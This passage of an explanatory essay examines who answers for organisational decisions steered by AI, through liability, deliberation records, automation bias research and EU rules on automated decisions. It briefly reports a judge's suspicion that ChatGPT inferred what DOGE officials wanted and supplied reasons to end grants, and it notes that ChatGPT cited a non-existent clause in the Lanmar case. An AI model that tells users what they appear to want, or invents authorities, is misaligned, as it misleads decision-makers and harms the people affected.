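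It is also unclear how much ChatGPT determined the selection. In a passage quoted by Techdirt (2026), McMahon suspected that it had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to end grants, and had supplied them. This resembles the second reading of *Krafton*, in which software justified what its users already intended. But Kim knew his own business, while the DOGE officials were sorting projects from a few lines of text. A poor label from ChatGPT could therefore have determined whether a particular project kept its grant, even if the general purpose came from people.

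McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that the two DOGE officials who used ChatGPT had meaningfully reviewed whether its reasons made sense, according to the extract in *DOGE used ChatGPT in a way that was both dumb and illegal* (2026). The officials could have checked quickly by picking fifty of the grants at random, reading the original applications, and counting how often ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

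## Who answers when an AI-steered decision goes wrong

A signature on an AI recommendation shows who had the right to decide, but it doesn't settle who should answer if the decision goes badly. Suppose the imaginary manufacturer closes its North plant because an AI report estimates that South's workers can learn to make North's special part in three months, but they need a year. Customers leave, the company owes some of them damages for late deliveries, and North's workers have lost their jobs without the closure producing the expected saving. Before the vote, an engineer had emailed the finance chief that a year was realistic, but the finance chief left the email out of the board's papers.

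### Four meanings of accountability

Asking who is accountable for this may mean asking who caused it, who is to blame, who owes an explanation, or who must pay or leave. These questions have different answers at the manufacturer.

| Question | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the harm? | The AI supplier, the finance chief and the board | Without the wrong estimate, the missing email or the vote, North would probably have stayed open |
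| Who is to blame? | Mainly the finance chief | He knew of the engineer's warning and could have passed it on |
| Who owes an explanation? | The board | It closed the plant, and workers and shareholders can fairly ask why |
| Who pays or leaves? | The company pays, and the chair may lose her seat | The company signed the contracts, and shareholders can remove a director without proving fault |

An organisation can deal with one of these and neglect the rest. The company might pay its customers but not explain the closure to the workers, or the chair might resign even though she had asked every sensible question.

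Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the explanations people owe each other from those public agencies owe citizens. They worry that AI moves discretion from officials to data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public can hardly scrutinise. If a council closes a library because of an AI ranking, a supplier's analyst may be the only person who could explain the ranking, and residents have no way to question her.

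### The responsibility gap

Blame is the hardest of the four to assign when the mistake came from software. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines there may be nobody to blame at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is fairly to blame for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Some machines change their own rules as they learn, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or control what they do in a particular case.
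3. When such a machine does harm, there may therefore be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The maker of an ordinary machine is responsible for defects, and the user is responsible for the rest because the operating manual lets her predict what the machine will do. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory. The error was also not a defect in the usual sense, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap in responsibility.

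The second premise applies only loosely to a boardroom. A rented language model normally stays the same until its vendor replaces it, so unlike the lift, it does not learn while in use. But its users still cannot predict its mistakes, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that complexity and opacity can produce a responsibility gap even if a system does not learn.

The first premise is more doubtful, because it is unclear how much a person has to foresee to be to blame. People blame boards for reckless strategies even though no board foresees exactly how a strategy will turn out. The manufacturer's directors could not have predicted this particular error about training time, but they could easily have predicted that an AI report might be wrong about something nobody had checked. They can therefore be to blame for relying on it, just as someone can be to blame for settling an important matter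 by tossing a coin. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) likewise denies that unpredictability is enough to excuse a system's makers and operators.

This reply leaves a smaller gap. List adapts a definition from Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap exists if an entity that nobody treats as responsible does something, no one else is fully responsible for it, and a person who had done the same thing would have been. Suppose the engineer's email had been among the files the AI system read, the board had paid for independent tests of the system, and the directors had asked about training and received a consistent answer. If the system still overlooked the email, perhaps no person was careless, although a human analyst who overlooked it would have been.

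The responsibility gap should be rare as long as the AI only advises, because a board that examines a closure properly will usually talk to an engineer. It becomes more likely if the AI is allowed to close plants by itself, because the directors can then more plausibly claim that they knew nothing about the error. List wants regulation to prevent organisations from avoiding liability by handing risky decisions to software. A California law in force since January 2026 does part of this. It bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, although other defences remain.

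### Blaming the organisation

Another reply is that the organisation itself can be to blame. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have argued that some organisations are agents that act on their own goals and beliefs. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the harm. Parliament later made it easier to convict an organisation of manslaughter for serious failures in how its senior managers run it.

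Formal results cited by List show that a company's beliefs can differ from those of its directors. Suppose three directors agree that the company should close North only if three claims are all true, and they vote on each claim separately.

| | North costs much more to run | South can make the part in time | South's supplier is secure | So close North? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
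| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each claim passes by two votes to one, so the company closes North, even though every director opposes the closure. Something similar could happen if finance, operations and purchasing each approved one part of an AI report and the system combined the parts into a recommendation. Each department might have done its job well, and the fault would lie in a procedure in which nobody was asked whether to close the plant.

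List considers an entity fit to be held responsible if it can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, has access to the information it needs, and controls its choice. A company with working ethics and compliance procedures can meet these conditions. In List's account, its members also remain responsible for their own parts, whether they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the organisation. He divides responsibility for an AI system similarly, so the executive who ran the manufacturer's system, the board that authorised its use and the supplier that designed it could each bear some.

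Blaming a company can be unjust to the people it harms. If the manufacturer pays a large fine, shareholders lose money and South's workers may lose their jobs, while the finance chief who hid the email may already work elsewhere. Blaming the organisation is therefore a supplement to blaming individuals, useful mainly when a procedure failed and no individual was at fault.

List also argues that an AI system could in principle meet his three conditions. He would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it met them or if its legal representatives took responsibility for its actions. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List, objects that requiring AI to meet the conditions is too onerous, since there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that transferring liability fills a responsibility gap only if there is an independent justification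 for holding the group responsible. Agreeing to pay for an AI system's mistakes does not by itself make its manufacturer blameworthy for them.

### People who take too much of the blame

The opposite error is to blame someone who could have done little to prevent the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's cases, the person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

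At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off the pumps that were still cooling the reactor, and about a third of its core melted. The operators made serious mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes likely. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred the level from a misleading reading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite repeated trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline nevertheless attributed it mainly to human error.

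In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been watching a television programme on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She bore some of the blame, but Elish argues that focusing on the nearest person can obscure others who had as much control or more, such as the people who expected one driver to stay alert for hours while the car drove itself.

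In a company, the nearest person is often whoever signed. An analyst who had an hour to approve the AI report on North, and no authority to delay the vote, would be a convenient person to dismiss. Directors, by contrast, can postpone a vote, demand another study or refuse to use the system. A director who ignored those powers cannot reasonably complain that she was a crumple zone. A part-time director who received the plan that morning, from a chief executive who had already announced it, has a better case.

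### Tracking and tracing

Matching blame to control requires knowing what control involves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. They treat the people and the software as one decision-making system. The tracking condition requires that system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and who properly understands both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

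They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies by looking for snow in the background, and so would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An AI system could recommend closing North for a similarly bad reason, for instance because most plants that companies have closed in the past were old. Even if closing North happens to be right, the decision fails the tracking condition if the recommendation would stay the same however long South needed to learn to make the part, or however much the board cared about redundancies, and the board would follow it anyway.

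A board that "cannot explain" an AI plan may be unable to explain how the model works, or why closing North is better than closing South. The first is compatible with tracking, because directors can test how a system responds without understanding its internal workings. The second is much more serious. The supplier's engineers know nothing about North, and the engineers at North don't understand the model. If no executive or director understands enough about both the plant and the model to defend the plan, the decision probably fails the tracing condition, even though the board voted unanimously for it.

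This failure does not excuse the board. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but people blame him because he chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to a pilot, who should check before take-off that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do what he may have to do. He can fairly rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that check, and responsibility shifts to them if they did it badly. Similarly, directors who approve a plan that cannot be explained are to blame for putting themselves in that position, unless someone competent had assured them, on good grounds, that they could rely on it.

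Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a decision can meet both conditions and still be bad, because people can fully control a system and use it for bad ends. The conditions also do not specify whose reasons count. A system that follows shareholders' reasons perfectly may ignore the workers', and people who disagree about what a company owes its workers will disagree about whether such a system meets the tracking condition.

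### What courts have ruled so far

No ruling yet appears to hold directors liable simply for adopting an AI system's strategy. The nearest cases concern conduct that would probably have been unlawful no matter who suggested it. Krafton, for instance, was held responsible for breaking a contract.

An Australian judgment comes closer to personal liability. Lanmar, a private company, had three equal shareholders, according to Cole and Cooper's *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*. Two of its directors, Drebber and O'Connor, asked ChatGPT how to remove a third, Landes. The business adviser Mark Neely (2026) writes that ChatGPT treated Landes as an underperforming employee and cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution. Drebber and O'Connor took no legal advice. On 10 July 2026 Justice Black of the New South Wales Supreme Court found that they had oppressed Landes,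 and remarked that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser". The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* reports that the two directors had cut Landes out of important management decisions and withheld dividends.

The wrong in Lanmar was oppression of a shareholder, which does not depend on whether directors took enough care over their analysis. The case is therefore of little help in judging a board that follows a poor AI report in good faith. Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making* offers a lawyer's prediction that such a board could face a claim in English law for lack of care if nobody had questioned the analysis.

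### Five ways to allocate the loss

Legislators and courts could make any of several parties pay for a bad AI-steered decision. The options differ in whose behaviour they would change and who would still lose money.

| Who pays | What this would deter | Who may go uncompensated |
|---|---|---|
| The person who approved | Signing without checking, but also sensible risks | Anyone whose loss exceeds her means, and outsiders to whom she owes no duty |
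| The organisation, regardless of fault | Buying or using AI carelessly | Its own shareholders, and everyone if it is insolvent |
| The AI supplier | Weak testing and exaggerated claims | Customers whose contracts cap the supplier's liability |
| An insurer | Little, unless premiums reflect how carefully the company uses AI | Anyone whose loss the policy excludes, or exceeds its limit |
| The AI system, as a legal person | Nothing directly, and people might take less care | Everyone, beyond whatever assets it holds |

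Personal liability gives an approver a strong reason to read what she signs, but also a reason to refuse the job or to choose the option that is easiest to defend later. A director with £1 million of savings cannot cover a £20 million loss. She owes her main duties to the company, so the company has to bring the claim, and its board may not want to sue one of its own members. Shareholders can sometimes sue on the company's behalf, but it is difficult. In *Hughes v Bellamy* (2026), a shareholder in the parent of an English AI start-up wanted to challenge the sale of the start-up's business to its managers. Under the strict rules for suing through a parent company, he had to produce initial evidence of fraud or of personal gain by directors who controlled the company. The judge refused permission, as Solicitors Journal's *High Court refuses double derivative claim permission in Hughes v Bellamy*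 reports.

Organisations already pay for some AI mistakes regardless of fault. For example, the manufacturer's customers can normally claim for late deliveries even if the board decided carefully. List suggests a wider rule of strict liability, under which the owners or operators of an AI system would pay for any harm it caused. The company could no longer defend itself by arguing that the error was unforeseeable, and outsiders would not have to show that a particular person was careless.

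Holding companies to a stricter liability rule for AI decisions than for human ones could encourage worse decisions. Suppose a bad choice of plant would cost outsiders £20 million, and that the AI system chooses badly 10% of the time and careful executives 15%. The expected harm is £2 million with AI and £3 million without it. If the company must pay for every AI mistake but only for careless human ones, it expects to pay £2 million if it uses AI and nothing if careful executives decide, so it would save money by choosing the more harmful method. Applying the same rule to AI and human decisions of the same type would avoid this.

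Supplier liability would put pressure on the party best able to correct an error that affects thousands of customers. It suits a mistake in the model better than a mistake about North, which the supplier has never seen. Commercial contracts commonly cap what a supplier owes, often at a sum related to its fees. If the manufacturer paid £200,000 a year and the cap were one year's fees, it would recover 1% of a £20 million loss. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive covers software, including AI, but it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover a company's lost profits. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm from AI.

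Insurance can pay for losses that were nobody's fault, and Matthias mentions it, along with taxation, as a way societies already share the cost of accidents. Insurers would find it difficult to price cover for strategic decisions because they would have few comparable past cases. They could also face many claims at once if one widely used model gave a thousand companies the same bad advice. Underwriters have begun to look at the problem, and *Who pays when AI gets it wrong in the boardroom?* (Folkard and Cornelius, 2026) considers it from the perspectives of both cyber insurance and directors' liability insurance. An error in an AI report might not be covered by either.

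Legal personality for AI has had the least success. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended exploring "electronic person" status for the most sophisticated robots, which would have to make good any damage they caused. List notes that such a system would need assets, guarantees or insurance. People would have to provide these, and could instead pay victims directly without creating another legal person. Personality might also let a company assign its riskiest decisions to an AI entity with only £10,000 to cover any damage. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from serving as company directors or officers.

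Of these schemes, holding the organisation liable probably protects outsiders best, provided it carries insurance and can recover part of the money from a supplier or executive who was at fault. The manufacturer would pay its customers first and argue with the finance chief and the vendor afterwards. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating new liability rules as a complete answer, because a company can pay everything it owes without anyone explaining the decision or changing how the next one is made.

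None of the schemes would do much for North's workers. Employees usually have no legal claim over a lawful plant closure, even if the analysis behind it was poor, so there may be no damages for anyone to pay. In Britain, they could expect redundancy pay, and the consultation before the closure would be their best chance to point out that South's workers needed a year to learn to make the part.

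## What a record of deliberation must show

North's workers could not tell from the closure announcement whether the imaginary manufacturer's board had considered how long South would need to learn to make their part. They or a court could find out from documented deliberation, meaning a record, made at the time, of the options, evidence, objections and reasons.

Such a record also helps directors defend themselves. As *Bekier* showed, the business judgment rule does not cover a matter that a director never considered, and a director who did consider it may have to prove that years later.

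Boards also need a record to learn from their decisions, because people misremember what they expected. In *"I Knew It Would Happen"* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. If South's workers do take a year, several directors will probably feel sure they always expected it.

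### What ordinary minutes leave out

British companies must keep minutes of directors' meetings for at least ten years, but the law says little about how much detail they need. In Australia, two professional bodies, the AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia, published guidance called *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025). According to Greatest Good's *Should boards use AI to take minutes?*, the guidance recommends that minutes give the rationale for a decision concisely, without becoming a transcript.

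Minutes are enough for most business, but they cover only the meeting. An AI system does most of its work beforehand, when an analyst words the question, chooses which files to upload, and perhaps runs the analysis several times. The minute "The board considered the paper on consolidation, discussed the risks and resolved to close North" could be accurate even if the analyst had left out the engineer's email about training, or the system had recommended closing South the day before.

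Some boards now also use AI to draft their minutes. AICD's *Mitigating risk when using AI in the boardroom* warns that these tools can invent facts and may struggle with strong accents, fast talkers and people who interrupt each other. If the tool can also read the board papers, it might add reasons from the AI report that no director gave. The record could then show a thoughtful debate about the closure when the board had discussed it for only two minutes. AI could draft the attendance list with little risk, but the company secretary should write the reasons from what the directors said, and the directors should correct them while they still remember the discussion.

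### What to write down

The record should begin with the directors' notes from before they opened the AI report, including the question as they first framed it. If the directors asked how to cut fixed costs and the report answers the question of which plant to close, a reader can see that the question changed. The notes should also give each director's provisional choice and the probabilities she assigns to the main uncertainties, so that a reader can tell whether the AI changed her mind and, later, whether the change was an improvement.

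The record should identify the AI model and its version, and include the full instructions, every source the system received and its output. Small differences in the model or what it is given can change the conclusion. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. It used 2,430 combinations of nine models with different instructions, questions and ways of presenting the number to show how such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions. The company should save the output because the vendor may withdraw the model before anyone tries to repeat the analysis.

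Anchoring is also a reason to record what the system saw first. Experiments reviewed in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that numbers in a prompt can shift a model's estimates even if they are irrelevant to the answer. So if an analyst includes the chief executive's guess at the savings from closing North, the AI's estimate may partly reflect that guess. Telling the AI to ignore it may not help. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied AI evaluators that could see earlier scores. In the numerical task where the researchers tested both methods, neither warning the model nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the bias.

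The record should also show the options the AI left out, which the directors can find by comparing its list with their own notes, and any checks that somebody made against evidence from outside the system. It should keep all objections, including unanswered ones, which are often the first thing to look at if the decision goes wrong.

The board should give its reasons in the same detail whether it accepts or rejects the recommendation. Otherwise, accepting becomes the easier choice. *Bias in the Loop* reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked company figures that an AI system had extracted. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more of the AI's mistakes.

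Finally, the record should set a date for review and name whoever made the decision, so that questions reach someone who can answer them. It should also say in advance what result would count as failure, because a board that chooses the criteria afterwards can usually choose ones that the decision meets.

### A specimen

Here is how the manufacturer's board might fill in the record, with invented names and figures.

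| Entry | The manufacturer's record |
|---|---|
| Question as the directors first put it, 2 March | How can we cut fixed costs by a fifth in two years and keep the customers who buy North's special part? |
| Views before the AI report, 4 March | Close North: five directors. Close South: two. Short weeks at both plants: two. Median estimate of the chance that South can make the part within six months: 40%. |
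| AI system, 6 March | Model, version, instructions and full output attached. The system received five years of accounts and all supplier contracts, but no training records or staff emails. It did not see the directors' views or the chief executive's paper. |
| AI recommendation | Close North by 30 September, saving £6 million a year. This assumes that South learns to make the part in three months. |
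| Options the AI left out | Selling spare land at North; hiring a contractor to make the part. Finance has since costed both. |
| Checks | Two engineers, asked separately, each estimated a year for training. Given that figure, the AI system recommended closing South instead. |
| Objections | Hussain: South relies on one supplier, and nobody has found another. No answer yet. |
| Decision and reasons | Reject the September closure and keep both plants open for now. Begin training at South, because losing the part's customers would cost more than some months' delay. |
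| Decided by | The board, six votes to three. For: Adeyemi (chair), Brandt, Costa, Doyle, Evans, Farrow. Against: Grant, Hussain, Ito. |
| Review | 1 October. The board will drop the plan to close North if fewer than half the trainees can make the part to standard. |

The check on training time is the most useful entry because it shows that the recommendation depended on a single figure for which the system had no good source. It also shows every director the engineers' estimate, so the finance chief could not leave it out of the papers.

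### Whether answering for a decision makes people more careful

No experiment appears to have tested a complete record of this kind on a board. Researchers have tested some of its steps, mostly on people doing short tasks alone.

In the 1990s, psychologists used simulated cockpits to study one of these steps, which is making people answer for their decisions. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes 80 students who did simplified flying tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions.

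In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people in a similar simulation made fewer errors of both types when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Professional pilots reacted differently. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots might do both. Directors, like pilots, already know they are responsible, so requiring one more signature may change little.

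The effect of accountability also depends on its timing and audience. Lerner and Tetlock concluded in their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, that people think more self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they must explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend their choice, and people who know what the audience wants often drift towards it. In *Do the Right Thing*, accountability could lead managers in a simulated advertising meeting to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

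The record could therefore make the thinking of the manufacturer's directors worse if they write it for a chief executive who wants to close North. They should know from the start that somebody outside management will read it, perhaps an independent reviewer whose opinion of the two plants nobody knows.

### Judging the process or the result

A record of deliberation mainly holds people accountable for how they decided, whatever the result. That seems fair for a plant closure, where luck affects the result. But *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that this kind of accountability improved judgement only in fairly simple tasks. The advantage disappeared in complex tasks, where people had to judge how several factors worked together, and strategic decisions are usually complex.

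Accountability for outcomes may improve forecasts. In a ten-month forecasting tournament in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered for process alone.

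This is a reason to put forecasts in the record. By October the board will know how many trainees can make the part, and can then score the directors' estimates and the AI's.

### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

"Cognitive forcing functions" are steps that make people think before they can accept an AI's suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time offered suggestions with explanations. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Before seeing it, others had to either make their own decision, click a button or wait 30 seconds.

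When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who faced one of these extra steps followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% of those who saw the suggestion immediately. They chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people with no AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so the extra steps removed only part of the harm. The steps also brought no overall improvement when questions the AI got right were included. The three steps did not differ clearly, so deciding first may be no better than waiting half a minute.

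*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with a language model. The 214 participants reviewed the model's plan for a writing task before deciding whether the model's draft was ready. One group had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both exercises did not help further and may have been worse. In separate interviews, users still thought the question about changing a step was more helpful.

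A board should ask "What does this recommendation assume?" and avoid adding many more questions. It also shouldn't choose its form by asking directors which version they like, because Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

These experiments give only modest evidence that writing down a view first improves accuracy. In Everett's trial, clinicians who formed their own opinion first did no better than those who saw the AI's opinion first. The better reason to keep the notes is that without them, nobody can tell afterwards whether the AI changed the decision.

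### Reasons written to look good

A board could decide in two minutes and have a language model write the whole record that evening. Dated entries make this harder. The company secretary can collect the directors' notes before releasing the AI report, and the system's logs should record when it ran. English courts are also wary of reasons that public bodies give after a decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), the Court of Appeal refused to let a council defend a housing decision with reasons that contradicted its original letter.

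Even notes written on time can be insincere. Lerner and Tetlock ask whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think, and readers cannot fully tell which from a record. A director who privately wants to please the chief executive can still write a balanced paragraph. The record can show that the board asked the engineers about training, but not that every director cared about the answer. Numerical forecasts partly address this, because anyone who writes down a probability she doesn't believe is likely to get a worse score.

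Recording also takes time. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who expected to justify their strategy to others took longer to decide and did worse at their own part of the task, although their AI partners did better. A board that makes five strategic decisions a year has time to write a page or two on each. If the company required the same record for every purchase order, staff would soon fill it in without thinking.

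### Frank discussion

Directors may hold back doubts if they expect them to be published. Some evidence for this comes from the United States Federal Reserve, whose interest-rate committee learned in 1993 that transcripts of its meetings would be made public after a delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but found that newer members prepared more thoroughly. They judged the overall effect on the discussion to be positive.

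The specimen needs much less detail than a transcript. It gives the directors' first views as totals and records the objections, but need not say who raised them. Hussain's name would appear next to her objection only if she wanted it there, as some directors do when they expect trouble. If the company normally deletes audio recordings once the directors have approved the minutes, it should do so here too, provided no dispute is expected. Some directors will still be more guarded than in private, particularly about colleagues, and the board can leave those discussions out of the record.

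### Legal privilege and disclosure

Companies in a lawsuit usually have to hand over relevant documents to the other side. Legal privilege exempts some documents, mainly confidential communications with lawyers about legal advice. Companies fear that AI conversations won't be exempt, or that privileged documents will lose their privilege if people paste them into those conversations.

A New York federal judge was apparently the first in the United States to rule on a defendant's conversations with a public AI platform. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) considered about 31 documents recording an executive's exchanges with Claude. The executive, who has pleaded not guilty to fraud, had used Claude to prepare possible defence arguments after learning that he was under investigation, and later gave the results to his lawyers.

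Rakoff rejected the claim of privilege because Claude is not a lawyer and the exchanges were not confidential. The privacy policy of Claude's maker allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. The executive had also not consulted Claude for legal advice, and giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards could not make them privileged. American law separately protects "work product", material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation. That protection did not apply either, because the executive had acted without his lawyers' direction and the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time.

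The ruling is narrower than some of the commentary on it suggests. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) disputes the claim that using AI for legal matters automatically waives privilege. Rakoff suggested that the result might differ if a lawyer had told the client to use the system. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that he also left open the question of non-public tools. In *Warner v Gilbarco*, which AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* presents as a paired ruling, a Michigan federal court protected work that a litigant without a lawyer had done with ChatGPT.

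Australian law would probably lead to a similar result on similar facts, according to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Generative AI and legal privilege*. Privilege there covers confidential documents made for the dominant purpose of legal advice or litigation, and a company can lose it by acting inconsistently with that confidentiality, as Mondaq explains. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial intelligence* says exchanges with an AI tool should be privileged if their purpose is legal and the tool keeps them confidential, which largely depends on whether the vendor trains its model on them. But Moore and Separovich stress in *When using AI risks waiving legal professional privilege* that there is no definitive position yet. Mallesons' *All above board* advises boards to prohibit directors from using open AI platforms to review board papers.

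For strategic decisions, much of this worry is misplaced. Which plant to close is mainly a commercial question, so the answer would rarely have been privileged even if a human analyst had written it. Sending the question through the company's own lawyer may not help either, because in-house lawyers often act for legal and commercial purposes at once, as MinterEllison's *Contentious AI* notes. The manufacturer does need to protect its lawyers' advice on matters such as redundancies and supply contracts. It should keep this advice in a separate file, let AI handle it only through a confidential tool under a lawyer's direction, and state in the record only that the board took advice.

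AI conversations can be used in court even if the organisation keeps no record of its deliberation, because the system has already stored them. Halter's *Generative AI Data, Attorney-Client Privilege, and the Work Product Doctrine* reports that American courts have treated such data as electronic documents that parties may have to disclose. Krafton's chief executive kept no careful record of deliberation, but the court read his surviving ChatGPT conversations. DLA Piper (2026), writing about New Zealand, advises organisations to assume that they may have to disclose prompts and outputs. Without a record made at the time, the manufacturer might have to explain an analyst's clumsy prompt with nothing to show how the board used the answer.

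The company still needs a retention policy, as Dhanawade and colleagues advise. It might keep the prompts and outputs that supported the final report until well after the review date, and delete abandoned drafts after 90 days. It must suspend deletion as soon as it expects a lawsuit, and the rule should cover directors' personal accounts. Deleting relevant conversations, as Krafton's chief executive did, makes it easier for a court to suspect that they contained damaging evidence.

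An honest record can still hurt the company that keeps it. If South's only supplier fails, a claimant's lawyer will quote Hussain's objection and the words "no answer yet". The directors could use the same page to prove that they knew about the risk and had not yet closed either plant. If they had closed North that week without dealing with her objection, the page would help the claimant. A board that expects this has a good reason to answer the objection before it votes.

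## Rules that stop AI recommendations from taking effect automatically

A record of deliberation is of little use if an AI recommendation took effect before anyone deliberated. Lawmakers have tried to stop recommendations from taking effect automatically in decisions such as refusing a loan or dismissing an employee. Most of their rules protect the individual affected, so they apply to few strategic decisions. Organisations have to cover most of the rest with their own policies.

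### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

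The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by paying somebody to sign whatever the computer produces. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA*. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender turned a woman down, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA outlined its method, withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said the lenders made the actual decisions.

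The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when the score was low. On those facts, the CJEU held that the credit agency's calculation of the score was itself a decision under Article 22, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have lost her protection. The agency would not have owed her an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

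In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the banks had formal authority over the loans, but the court placed legal duties on the scoring agency, which had real authority. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that this result depended on a factual finding about how banks behaved. If a bank regularly lent to people with low scores, the agency could more plausibly describe its score as advice. The court did not say how often lenders must follow a score before the score counts as a decision.

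### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates the system itself as well as the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the systems perform, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

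These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use. The listed uses include recruitment, dismissal, the assessment of borrowers and access to public benefits, but not business strategy.

Even a system on the list can be exempt from most of the duties if it does not materially influence the outcome, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically assess people's personal characteristics. Anyone who thinks that advice already steers decisions would object to the exemption, because listing the options is preparatory work but may determine what the organisation chooses.

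### How much human involvement is enough

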